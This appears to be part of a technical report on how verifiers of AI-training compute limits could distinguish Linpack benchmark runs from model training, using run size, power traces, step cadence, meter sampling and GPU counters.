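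A single run can exceed the lowest threshold, 10²² operations. All four of the large HPL runs in the earlier table did, although Frontier's exceeded it by only 2%. Aurora's HPL-MxP run passed 10²³. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a monitor that mistook any of these runs for training would have to report unapproved training. A single run on a cluster of about 150,000 B200s could pass the treaty's 10²⁴ limit, assuming the matrix takes 2 bytes per entry and fills 90% of the memory.

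The EU's lower figure causes fewer problems because it comes with a second condition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A Linpack run produces only a list of numbers, so it could never meet the second condition. An inspector could check that condition, but not with a power meter. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10²² operations, which every exascale HPL run in the table would have exceeded.

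On smaller clusters, a benchmark run is easier to distinguish from training. With 1,000 chips like those in the example, an HPL-MxP run takes six minutes and performs 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations, so it would take about 70 such runs to reach 10²². Training to 10²² on those chips would take seven hours, and training to 10²⁴ would take 29 days. The gap narrows as clusters grow, because a larger cluster can do more operations in one benchmark run and needs less training time to reach a fixed threshold. On 100,000 chips, training to 10²³ takes 42 minutes, which is less time than the benchmark takes.

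Regulators may need low thresholds, because developers can now train strong models with less computation. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) adds that this includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, and considers the low figure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's most powerful models used more.

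A reporting rule at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of those models. Some models need far less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, equal to 28 of the example's HPL-MxP runs. If regulators respond to such models by lowering their thresholds, it will be harder to tell benchmarks from the training they want to detect by the size of a run. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold still leaves a wide margin, because reaching it would take 69 runs or almost three days of continuous training on the example cluster.

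### Using run length in a detector

A verifier who knows how many chips and how much memory a cluster has can calculate the longest plausible Linpack run and add a margin for slow programs. A job that runs at full speed for longer than that, without a break, is not a single Linpack run. A cutoff of 12 hours would be well above the length of every run in the table. But in 12 hours, training on the example cluster would use 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A verifier enforcing the EU rule could wait that long, but 12 hours would be too late to enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, because training would cross that limit after seven hours.

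Existing detectors decide much faster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 98.15% accuracy with five seconds of telemetry and 98.21% with 30 seconds. Neither window is long enough to show whether a job will end after an hour or continue for a month. The classifier also had little chance to learn the difference, because the 1,404 runs in its data averaged less than three minutes. A verifier could still use it for a first alert, then wait to see how long the job lasts before demanding an explanation.

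Job length works better for ruling out a benchmark than for confirming one. A job that stops after an hour might be Linpack, but it might also be a small experiment, brief further training of an existing model, or a large training run that crashed. The last possibility matters most on a big cluster, because developers save the weights regularly and can resume from the latest copy after a fault. A month of training may therefore consist of many separate jobs, each no longer than a Linpack run.

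For this reason, a verifier has to add up the operations from successive jobs. EU law requires this too, since its 10²⁵ threshold refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model (guidelines, as copied by PPC Land, 2025). But a monitor that cannot tell what each job was would also add up benchmark runs. An operator who repeated the example's HPL-MxP run without a break, perhaps to test new hardware, would reach 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in 29, as quickly as by training at the same speed. To avoid counting these runs as one long training run, the monitor would have to recognize each factorization as a separate task, either by the way its work shrinks towards the end or from a record of when each job started and stopped.

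## How does its power draw differ from that of training?

The power draw of a Linpack run climbs at the start, stays high for most of the run and declines as the trailing matrix shrinks and less work remains. In a large training run, power dips and recovers about once per training step, while the average stays roughly level for days or weeks. The decline is well documented in measurements of HPL. A Linpack run also proceeds in steps, but so far their rhythm can be compared with that of training only by calculation.

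### Power over the course of an HPL run

Much of the public data on Linpack's power draw comes from the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by HPL operations per unit of energy. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose et al., 2015) compared the average power in the first and last fifths of HPL runs on four machines.

| Machine | Main processors | Run time | First fifth (kW) | Last fifth (kW) | Change |
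|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse | CPUs only | 7 hours | 398.1 | 398.2 | 0% |
| Sequoia | CPUs only | 28 hours | 11,628.7 | 11,244.2 | −3% |
| Piz Daint | CPUs and GPUs | 1.5 hours | 873.8 | 698.4 | −20% |
| L-CSC | CPUs and GPUs | 1.5 hours | 63.9 | 46.8 | −27% |

Power barely changed on the machines that had only ordinary processors (CPUs), but it fell by a fifth or more on those with GPUs. This is probably because GPUs finish the updates so quickly that they spend more and more time waiting for other work as the matrix shrinks. The averages understate how far power falls at the very end, because a machine running at constant speed would start the last fifth of the run with a trailing matrix still 58% as wide as the original.

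A public repository of HPL power traces, *hpl phases*, includes more recent machines. During a seven-minute run on a 34-node GPU system, power draw was smooth, with a strong drop at the end. Frontier's two-hour trace, averaged over 15-second intervals, also drops in the end phase. But it has some earlier dips, when parts of the machine synchronized, and a jump partway through, when the program switched algorithms. A detector built to match one smooth curve could therefore miss a genuine HPL run.

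Faults can add further dips. *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023) describes HPL runs on a British supercomputer without GPUs, during which power repeatedly fell briefly and then recovered. To find the cause, the operators ran HPL on individual nodes across the system and found that some consistently performed poorly.

### How the Green500 dealt with falling power

Because of this decline, an operator could make a machine look more efficient in the Green500 ranking than it was by measuring power only late in the run. The ranking's measurement rules come from the EEHPC WG, a working group on energy-efficient supercomputing, and define three quality levels. Scogland and colleagues describe the rules as they stood around 2015. Level 1, the least demanding, required one reading per second for at least a fifth of the middle 80% of the run, or for one minute if that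 was longer. Operators could measure as little as 1/64 of the machine and scale up the result. Levels 2 and 3 required them to measure power over the full run.

Level 1 suited older machines, whose power was nearly constant. On GPU machines, the choice of measurement interval made a large difference. In November 2013, the operators of the Japanese cluster TSUBAME-KFC reduced their measured power by 10.9% by choosing the most favorable interval. The L-CSC team measured its entire run, but calculated that it could have gained much more by choosing an interval. *The L-CSC cluster* (Rohr, Neškovic and Lindenstruth, 2018) puts the possible overstatement of efficiency at up to 30%. According to Rohr and colleagues, version 2.0 of the methodology prohibits measuring only a low-power period.

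A detector that examines only a few seconds or minutes of a long run has the same weakness, because it would usually record only the plateau, where power falls too slowly to notice. To use the decline as evidence of Linpack, a verifier has to keep the readings and compare the end of a job with its beginning. A training job that ends or crashes should drop from its usual level almost at once, with no gradual decline first.

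Part of the decline may come from cooling. Rohr and colleagues programmed L-CSC's fans to slow down as the load and temperature fell, which saved power towards the end of the run. An operator who kept the fans at a fixed speed would get a slightly flatter power curve from the same computation.

### Power during HPL-MxP

Nobody appears to have published a power trace of HPL-MxP on a large machine. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurements, from runs of HPL and HPL-MxP on single Frontier nodes with four GPUs each. Each benchmark's power trace had a short initial stage while the program set up the matrix, then a long plateau and a brief tail. The GPUs drew most of the node's power, and the other components drew a nearly constant amount.

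HPL-MxP drew about as much power on the plateau as HPL did, so the level of power does not show whether a chip is multiplying 16-bit or 64-bit numbers. However, HPL-MxP drew that power for a much shorter time. Over 128 runs, it used an average of 38.5 kilojoules per run, compared with 179.9 for HPL on a matrix of the same size. At the GPUs' combined limit of 2,240 watts, those amounts of energy would last 17 and 80 seconds respectively.

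These short single-node runs involved no traffic between nodes, so they probably understate the decline on a large machine. For Aurora's full-scale HPL-MxP run, Goto and colleagues plotted speed instead of power. After a brief warm-up, the speed stayed high for a long time and then fell gradually. Power should follow a similar curve but fall less steeply, because a waiting chip still draws some power.

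The iterative refinement at the end should add a sharper drop in power on some machines. On Aurora, the GPUs do most of the factorization but the CPUs do the refinement, so the GPUs should be nearly idle during this last phase. On a machine that also refines on its GPUs, memory speed would probably limit them, and their power would fall less. Both predictions are inferences from how the program works. The tail in the single-node measurements is too brief to show how long the phase would last on thousands of nodes.

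### The rhythm of synchronous training

The usual description of training power comes from a model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues take their assumed training rate of 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second from this model. In the model, step length varies by about 10%, and computation fills 55 to 80% of each step. Power is about 30% lower during the rest of the step, while the chips synchronize.

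Average power would then be 87 to 94% of the level during computation, so a slow meter would register training as a high, nearly flat load. The power level would not distinguish training from Linpack's plateau either, because both can push chips to their power limit. McDaniel and colleagues found that HPL held Frontier's GPUs at their limit of 560 watts each, and that their clocks slowed from 1,700 to 1,240 MHz to stay within it. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the power limit to slow training at Meta, except when the chips are waiting for memory or the network.

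In Ko and Zhu's model, power swings are slower and larger during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. Fine-tuning runs at 0.3 to 0.7 steps per second, and power falls by about 80% between bursts of computation.

Ko and Zhu based their figures on evidence that included grid-monitoring reports of oscillations near 1 Hz (one cycle per second) and GPU profiling. They had no public measurements from the newest data centers to test the model against. The figures are therefore reasonable typical values, but a real training run could have a cadence outside the range or a much smaller dip.

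Measurements since then support the general pattern. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) includes a power trace derived from a training job on Nvidia H100s. Power moves between its peak and idle levels when the job starts, stops or fails, and when the chips communicate or save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights). Ardestani and colleagues observed large synchronized swings in a Meta data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which they attribute to communication that does not overlap with computation.

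The deep dips in power during large training runs come mainly from thousands of chips waiting at the same time. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single Nvidia A100, which had no other chips to wait for, its power still rose and fell with the training steps, but only by about 0.4%.

### Smoothing the swings

Operators have good reason to remove these swings, which can destabilize the grid and damage equipment. Meta did so with a software smoother that runs continuously alongside training and gives the tensor cores meaningless calculations when the real work pauses. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip by itself, and it backs off when it detects that it is competing with training. Ardestani and colleagues report that the smoother completely removed the training pulses on a cluster-wide job and slowed training by less than 3%.

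Hardware can do the same without wasting computation. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack of servers that spreads millisecond-long changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more. A meter on the grid side of such a rack would register only slow changes. The active filter design also works inside the power supply.

Smoothing of this kind would hide the regular swings in training's power draw but leave most of Linpack's decline intact, because on a large cluster the decline takes many minutes, far longer than the smoothing period. A verifier who found a level load could still tell that it lacked the decline of a large HPL run on GPUs, but would find it harder to identify the load, because a steady inference service might look the same.

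Software smoothing could also flatten the late decline in a benchmark's power draw if the operator enabled it for the run. It would fill the growing pauses near the end, when there is less real work to compete with. But it would waste energy in any run meant for the Green500.

An honest operator may install smoothing equipment just to protect the grid, so its presence isn't evidence of hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the equipment and the chips. If the equipment stores energy, a meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm as the training to keep the outside load flat.

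### Linpack's own rhythm

A Linpack run takes one step per panel of the matrix. If the phases of a step draw different amounts of power, the run's power draw rises and falls with each step, as it does in training. The speed of the machine and the size of the matrix are enough to estimate how often this happens.

As in the earlier calculation of run time, suppose that C chips each sustain R operations per second. When the trailing matrix has m rows, updating it takes 2m²NB operations, where NB is the width of a panel. The time for one step is therefore

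step time = 2 × NB × m² / (CR)

At the start, m equals n, the full width of the matrix. The starting cadence, f₀, is one divided by the time of this first step:

f₀ = CR / (2 × NB × n²)

The number of chips cancels out. If each chip has M bytes of memory for the matrix and each entry takes s bytes, n² equals CM/s, and

f₀ = R × s / (2 × NB × M)

Doubling the number of chips doubles both the number of matrix entries to update and the speed of updating them, so each step takes the same time. How quickly the steps repeat at the start of a run depends on each chip's speed and memory, the number format and the panel width.

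The cadence then rises. About ⅔m³ operations remain when the trailing matrix has m rows, and at constant speed the remaining work falls steadily to zero over the run time T. After time t, m³ is therefore n³ × (1 − t/T). Substituting this into the step time gives

cadence = f₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−2/3)

The cadence rises to 1.6 times its starting value halfway through the run and to four times its starting value when an eighth of the time remains.

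The next table applies these formulas to two hypothetical clusters and the two large runs on Aurora. The hypothetical runs fill 90% of the chips' memory. All the results are calculated, not measured. The last column gives the share of the run that falls between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, the band in which Kimpson and colleagues look for signs of training.

| Run | Speed per chip (10¹² operations per second) | Panel width | Starting cadence | Share of run in the band |
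|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL on 80 GB chips | 45 | 512 | 4.9 Hz | None |
| HPL-MxP on 192 GB chips, 2 bytes per entry | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1.4 Hz | 24% |
| Aurora, HPL | 18 | 384 | 1.6 Hz | 9% |
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | 204 | 1,536 | 1.1 Hz | 45% |

HPL on the 80 GB chips starts at a cadence well above the band typical of training and moves further away from it. HPL-MxP on the 192 GB chips starts inside the band and leaves it after about a quarter of the run. Aurora's HPL-MxP run would have stayed inside for well over an hour. Even its HPL run would have spent about 25 minutes there, partly because using ordinary server memory allowed a larger matrix per accelerator, which made the steps longer.

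These results depend on the panel width, which the operator chooses. With panels of 2,048 columns instead of 4,096, the run on 192 GB chips would start at 2.8 Hz and never enter the band. A verifier therefore cannot predict the starting cadence from the hardware alone.

The direction in which the cadence changes is more useful. In Ko and Zhu's model, each training run's cadence varies around a fixed value. Kimpson and colleagues add a slow drift, for example from overheating chips or congested links, but the cadence tends to return to its usual value. Linpack's cadence should keep rising until the factorization ends.

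Cluster size does not affect the starting cadence, but the cadence rises more slowly on a larger machine, so the rise takes longer to become apparent. Aurora's HPL-MxP cadence would increase by only about 0.02 Hz in the first five minutes, much less than the ordinary variation between training steps. After an hour, it would have risen from 1.14 to 1.48 Hz. On 10,000 of the 192 GB chips, the whole run would last 28 minutes, and the cadence would rise from 1.4 to 1.6 Hz in the first five minutes.

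The calculation assumes constant speed, which is a simplification. Aurora ran faster than its average early on and slower towards the end, so its first steps would have been somewhat shorter than calculated. Goto and colleagues found that in Aurora's large HPL run, swapping rows eventually took longer than the matrix multiplication. Late in such a run, the cadence would still rise, but more slowly than the formula predicts, because the time for swaps shrinks more slowly than the time for updates.

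### Why the rhythm may be too faint to see

The power draw shows a rhythm only if it changes during each step. Linpack programmers use look-ahead to prevent the pauses that would cause such changes. In *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures*, Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues (2023) found that when the updates were long, GPU computation could hide the time taken by all other phases except the row swaps. HPL-MxP has no row swaps, so its rhythm may be even fainter.

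A short pause also affects the power signal much less than a long one. If power falls by 30% for a third of every step, as it might in training, the signal's sine-wave component at the step frequency has an amplitude of about 17% of full power. If the same fall lasts only 1% of the step, the amplitude is 0.6%. The 1% is illustrative, but the resulting amplitude is close to that of the faint rhythm Kimpson and colleagues measured on a single A100.

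The processes in a Linpack run don't all do the same work at the same time. They form a grid, and only one column of it factorizes a given panel. On Aurora, this was 152 of the 19,000 processes in the HPL-MxP run, or 0.8%. The panel factorization therefore hardly changes the power draw of the whole machine unless the other processes have to wait for the result.

The dips in power may deepen towards the end of the run, when the updates are too short to hide the communication. By the time the trailing matrix is half its original width, the calculated frequency of the dips has risen to four times its starting value, or about 4.6 Hz for Aurora's HPL-MxP run. The dips would therefore be deepest after their frequency had risen above the range typical of training.

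The traces in *hpl phases* do not settle the question. The smooth power trace of the 34-node GPU system is consistent with a faint rhythm, but one reading per second is too slow to show swings at several hertz. A 630-node CPU system had large power variations in very short patterns during a run of more than nine hours, which may reflect individual steps or something else. McDaniel and colleagues say their method also works for runs on many nodes, and a trace of HPL-MxP at its resolution would be the most direct test.

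### Which meters could resolve it

A meter can identify a rhythm reliably only if it takes more than two readings per cycle and does not average away the difference between them. The table gives the resulting theoretical limits for several meters.

| Meter | How often it reads | Rhythms it can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power supply at Meta | Average over one second, logged every few seconds | None near 1 Hz |
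| Green500 meter at Level 1 | Once per second | Below 0.5 Hz |
| Frontier's node sensors | Every 0.1 seconds | Below 5 Hz |
| Frontier's on-chip energy counters | Every 0.001 seconds | Below 500 Hz |
| Current probe on one H200 | 10 million times per second | From 34 Hz upwards |

Even the slowest of these meters could record Linpack's decline, and collecting one reading per second from a whole supercomputer is practical. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that throughout 2020, Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected more than 100 measurements every second from each of the 4,626 nodes of Summit, an earlier supercomputer there. But a meter on the whole building would show a proportionally smaller decline. Ko and Zhu estimate that cooling, networking and storage typically account for 40 to 50% of a data center's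 consumption. If these stayed constant, a 20% fall in the servers' power would lower the total by only 10 to 12%.

Detecting the rhythm requires a faster meter. Ten readings per second would be enough to detect the cadence at the start of every run in the cadence table, though only barely for HPL on 80 GB chips. For simulated training, the two readings per second that Kimpson and colleagues require were enough only if each reading averaged power over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second would cancel a 1 Hz rhythm completely, because each reading would cover one whole cycle.

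Sampling too slowly can also make a fast rhythm look like a slow one. At two readings per second, HPL's calculated 4.9 Hz rhythm would appear at about 0.9 Hz, in the middle of the training band. As the true frequency rose, the apparent frequency would move up and down between zero and 1 Hz. Averaging each reading over half a second would shrink the 4.9 Hz swing to about 13% of its size, and filtering out fast changes before sampling would shrink it further. The verifier could also read the meter at a different rate to check whether the apparent frequency shifts, which would happen only if the rhythm were false.

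A meter with a high sampling rate may still be unsuitable. The current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to changes faster than 34 Hz, so it cannot directly measure the slow decline of a Linpack run or a swing at 1 Hz. It can still record how the fast fluctuations change from one phase of a step to the next. Chip telemetry can respond too slowly. On Frontier's GPUs, the built-in power reading is an average that takes a few seconds to register a jump from idle to full load, so McDaniel and colleagues calculated power from successive readings of the energy counter to recover changes within milliseconds.

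## How does its use of memory and arithmetic units differ?

Counters built into an accelerator can record how busy its arithmetic units are, how full its memory is and how fast data moves between the two. These readings can be nearly the same for HPL-MxP and transformer training when averaged over a few minutes. The two workloads are easier to tell apart by how the readings change during a run and by which number formats the chip uses.

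### Readings that look alike

The most widely available reading is GPU utilization, the share of time in which at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) is active. It doesn't depend on what the kernel computes or how much of the chip it occupies, so Linpack and training can both keep it near 100%. Utilization that high would be unusual on a scientific supercomputer. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers a month of readings from 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with Nvidia A100s. Median utilization in jobs on 512 or more GPUs was about 20%, so high utilization would distinguish a benchmark from those jobs, but not from training.

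Average tensor-core activity is not much better at distinguishing Linpack from training. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score works out at about 38% of its accelerators' 16-bit peak, and Meta reached 38 to 43% of peak when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on H100s. An average also doesn't show how activity was spread across cores and time. As Nvidia's *Profiling* explains, a reading of 20% could mean that every tensor core was busy for a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of them were busy all the time.

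Both workloads also fill the memory, which is less common in other jobs. Cankur and colleagues found that 55% of the jobs that requested 80 GB GPUs never used more than half of that memory.

Memory occupancy should stay nearly flat during both Linpack and training. Linpack overwrites its matrix in place, so the memory stays full even as the trailing matrix shrinks. Training software allocates and frees memory within every step, but PyTorch, the most common framework, keeps freed blocks reserved for reuse. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) describes an exception with an older PyTorch method for splitting a model across GPUs, where memory use can spike when the program needs space for the next layer before it has released the previous one.

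### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. A chip can only work as fast as its memory supplies data, which gives a simple limit known as the roofline model. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) writes it as

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

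The limits set by memory bandwidth and peak arithmetic rate meet at an intensity called the ridge. A program below the ridge is memory-bound, so the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives, while a program above it is compute-bound. Kurzynski and colleagues give a 16-bit peak of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for AMD's MI300X and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so its ridge is at about 245 operations per byte.

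The intensity of Linpack's trailing-matrix update follows from its size. Suppose one chip holds a square part of the trailing matrix with m rows, and stores each entry in 2 bytes. The update takes 2m²NB operations, where NB is the panel width. The chip has to read and write all m² entries and read two strips of m × NB entries, which comes to 4m² + 4mNB bytes. The intensity is therefore

intensity = (NB / 2) × m / (m + NB)

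An MI300X has 192 GB of memory. If the matrix fills 90% of it, m starts at about 294,000. With panels of 4,096 columns, the update then performs 2,020 operations per byte.

A typical multiplication in a transformer layer combines T tokens (pieces of text), each represented by k numbers, with a k-by-n matrix of weights. This takes 2Tkn operations and moves 2(Tk + kn + Tn) bytes in 16-bit precision, so the intensity is 1 / (1/T + 1/k + 1/n) operations per byte. Kurzynski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, on eight MI300X chips. In one configuration, each chip processed two sequences of about 4,096 tokens at a time. The table gives the calculated intensities for two of that model's multiplications and for other operations in the two workloads.

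| Operation | Operations per byte (calculated) |
|---|---|
| HPL-MxP update, panels of 4,096 columns | 2,020 |
| HPL-MxP update, panels of 1,536 columns | 764 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiplication that widens the layer from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers | 2,294 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiplication after attention | 1,638 |
| Normalization in a transformer layer | About 1 |
| Weight update with the Adam optimizer | About 0.4 |
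| Substitution during HPL-MxP refinement | About 1 |

With the wider panels, the arithmetic intensity of the HPL-MxP update falls between those of the two multiplications in Llama, and all three are far above the ridge. A detector that classified jobs only by the intensity of their main operation could not tell the benchmark from Llama. The operator can also change the benchmark's intensity by choosing a different panel width, and storing the trailing matrix in 32-bit numbers would roughly halve it.

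These figures are upper limits because they assume each number moves between memory and the chip as few times as possible. A real program has to fetch some numbers repeatedly, since the fast memory on the chip is far too small to hold such matrices. *TokenJoule* (2026) lists the A100's main on-chip cache as 40 MB.

Cankur and colleagues estimated arithmetic intensity without slowing the jobs down. Every 10 seconds, they multiplied the share of time each type of arithmetic unit was active by that unit's peak speed. They did the same for memory, then divided the arithmetic rate by the memory rate. By this measure, 81% of Perlmutter's jobs were memory-bound. Selecting only compute-bound jobs would therefore exclude most scientific work but keep both Linpack and training. But the estimate depends on knowing the number format, because the same tensor-core activity can represent twice as many operations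 in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What changes during a run

The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic hardly changes during Linpack's factorization. In the 4,096-column example, the arithmetic intensity is still about 1,800 when the trailing matrix has shrunk to a tenth of its original width. Tensor-core activity and memory traffic should therefore both stay level for most of the run, then fall together as the chips spend more time waiting.

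Training alternates between kinds of work within each step. Kurzynski and colleagues found that matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. Most of the rest went to attention, which relates the tokens in a sequence to one another, and to simpler operations such as normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers. Normalization is memory-bound because it does little arithmetic on each number. Attention used to be memory-bound too, but the version in this test, FlashAttention, keeps its intermediate results on the chip. It still used the matrix units less fully than ordinary matrix multiplication did, because it mixes multiplication with other arithmetic.

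This mixture should give training more memory traffic on average than HPL-MxP for the same tensor-core activity, but a detector could not rely on the average. At peak speed, the HPL-MxP update would use 12% of the MI300X's memory bandwidth with 4,096-column panels and 32% with 1,536-column panels. If training spent a fifth of its time on memory-bound operations at 80% of the bandwidth, and the rest at the 11% that Llama's widening multiplication needs, it would average 25%, which is between the two HPL-MxP values. The one-fifth share is illustrative, but the example shows that a verifier would need to know the panel width to conclude anything from the average.

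The cycle itself is better evidence, if the counters are fast enough to record it. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a standard monitoring tool, averages its readings over one second by default, but can average over as little as a tenth of a second. At the faster setting, it would take seven to 20 readings per step of a training run that completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. That should be enough to distinguish computation from long pauses for communication, but individual layers would pass too quickly to be distinguished.

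The weight update would probably also be too short to show up clearly in a reading averaged over 100 milliseconds. Adam, a common optimizer, reads four numbers for each weight and writes three, or 28 bytes in 32-bit precision. When eight MI300X chips share eight billion weights, each chip has to move about 28 GB, which takes roughly 5 milliseconds at full bandwidth. Kurzynski and colleagues measured only a marginal contribution from this phase, though gaps between its many small kernels made it less efficient than the calculation assumes. Gargiulo and Kulp could recognize the update with a probe that measured electric current, partly because they sampled much faster and their single chip had to update the whole model.

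HPL-MxP ends with a refinement phase that has no counterpart in training. The tensor cores should fall idle while the program works in 64-bit arithmetic. On one chip, this phase would be memory-bound, because each substitution reads every entry of L and U but performs only two operations on each. But an MI300X can read 173 GB of factors in 33 milliseconds, so a handful of iterations would spend less than a second reading memory. On a large cluster, the chips would probably spend much longer waiting for each other, since each block of unknowns depends on the blocks already solved. A verifier should therefore expect idle tensor cores and some 64-bit activity at the end of the run, but not necessarily heavy memory traffic.

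### Traffic to storage

Linpack hardly uses storage. It generates its matrix from a formula, so it has no dataset to read, and it normally writes only a short results file. Training reads data throughout and regularly saves checkpoints.

Reading training text is hard to notice because the data rate is so low. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The earlier example cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 400 × 10¹² operations per second, would process about 16 million tokens per second with a 405-billion-weight model, the size of the largest Llama 3. At 4 bytes per token, the whole cluster would read 66 MB per second, which a single disk could supply. Training on images and video would require reading far more data.

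Checkpoints are much larger. If the developer saves 14 bytes per weight (a 16-bit copy, a 32-bit copy and the optimizer's two 32-bit averages), a checkpoint of the same model takes 5.7 terabytes. A monitor on the storage system could detect bursts of that size without reading the contents. If a job runs for many hours without such bursts, that is good evidence that it isn't training, because a fault would destroy all the unsaved work. The evidence is weaker for a one-hour job, which might end before the first checkpoint is due.

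Linpack and training are harder to tell apart by the traffic between the GPU and the server's ordinary memory. Nvidia's version of HPL has an optional mode that keeps part of the matrix in ordinary memory. The company recommends keeping 6 to 16 GiB there on standard servers, and 50 to 90 GiB on its Grace systems, which have faster connections between processor and GPU. Training can also move weights or optimizer data to ordinary memory to save space on the GPU, so steady traffic could come from either workload. In Linpack, the traffic should decline as the trailing matrix shrinks, whereas in training it should recur at every step.

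### Number formats and the counters that expose them

Plain HPL is easy to recognize if a counter can show that the multiplications are 64-bit. HPL-MxP is harder to recognize because it uses 16-bit multiplication, as training often does. Kurzynski and colleagues used BF16, one of the two 16-bit formats that HPL-MxP programs use.

Some training now uses shorter number formats. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for its V3 model in FP8, an 8-bit format, and Nvidia has since trained models in a 4-bit format. The current rules don't allow ranked HPL-MxP runs to use either format for factorization. Sustained 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point activity would therefore be evidence against a ranked run, although a private HPL-MxP run or an emulated HPL run could produce 8-bit activity.

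Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation onwards have counters that distinguish some of these formats, available through an interface called GPM. Nvidia's *GPM Enums* lists separate readings for half-precision, integer and double-precision work on the tensor cores. The table shows which readings should rise during the main phase of each workload, based on the number formats rather than measurements.

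| Workload | Main multiplication format | Tensor-core reading that should rise |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | 64-bit floating point | Double precision |
| HPL-MxP, ranked | 16-bit floating point | Half precision |
| HPL, emulated with integers | 8-bit integer | Integer |
| HPL, emulated with FP8 | 8-bit floating point | FP8, if the tool has such a reading |
| Training in BF16 | 16-bit floating point | Half precision |
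| Training in FP8 | 8-bit floating point | FP8, if the tool has such a reading |

A separate FP8 reading may be hard to find. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists only integer, double, half and "any" as GPM's tensor categories. Nvidia's guide to DCGM describes only one overall tensor-core reading. With GPM, a verifier might still infer FP8 work from high activity under "any" and low activity in the named formats, unless the chip counts FP8 as half precision.

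Other readings are less informative than their names suggest. GPM's "FP16" utilization covers only arithmetic outside the tensor cores, so it could stay close to zero during 16-bit training or HPL-MxP. DCGM's FP32 reading also includes integer arithmetic. HPL-MxP needs some 32-bit arithmetic, as *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) notes, but probably too little to stand out in a large run. Training uses 32-bit arithmetic for weight updates and often for normalization, so a higher FP32 reading is at most a weak sign of training.

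Basic telemetry does not show which number format a chip is using. None of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari collected separates tensor-core work from other computation, let alone 16-bit from 64-bit multiplication. AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, for its monitoring software, marks the reading for matrix-unit activity as deprecated and unsupported on every platform. This matters for Linpack because the supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan both use AMD accelerators. Their operators could still get detailed counts with a profiler, a tool that programmers use to find out why their code is slow.

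### Measurements so far

Public counter measurements of HPL-MxP are hard to find, and those of HPL are limited. Wassermann and colleagues ran Nvidia's version of HPL and several scientific programs on a single GPU to check GPM against Nvidia's detailed profiler, Nsight Compute. They repeated short programs until each job lasted at least two hours. Their comparison covered how busy the chip's processor cores were, but not memory traffic or tensor formats, which matter most for distinguishing Linpack from AI training.

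Changes in clock speed are a problem for any detector that uses these counters. GPM calculates core activity as a share of clock cycles, and a chip slows its clock when it is idle, which distorts an average that includes both busy and idle periods. Wassermann and colleagues found that the raw values differed from the profiler's by 28 percentage points on average, and by 2.3 points after they corrected for clock speed. Tensor-core readings appeared to depend on clock speed too. A verifier comparing a job's plateau with its end would need to make a similar correction, because the chip's clock speed may change as Linpack's load falls.

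*TokenJoule* used Nsight Compute to check a model that predicts how many bytes a training or inference workload moves and how many matrix operations it performs. Over 151 runs, the predictions were off by an average of 3.3% on A100s and 6.6% on H100s, which supports using calculated arithmetic intensities for transformers. No similar check seems to exist for HPL-MxP, so its steady balance between arithmetic and memory traffic and its final change to 64-bit work remain inferences from the algorithm.

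Detailed profilers are too slow for continuous monitoring. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown from comprehensive profiling at two to ten times. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for one proposed monitor based on Nsight Compute. Profiling can also change the behaviour it records. Kurzynski and colleagues could collect only two or three counters at a time on the MI300X, and collecting them forced kernels to run one after another, which removed the usual overlap between computation and communication.

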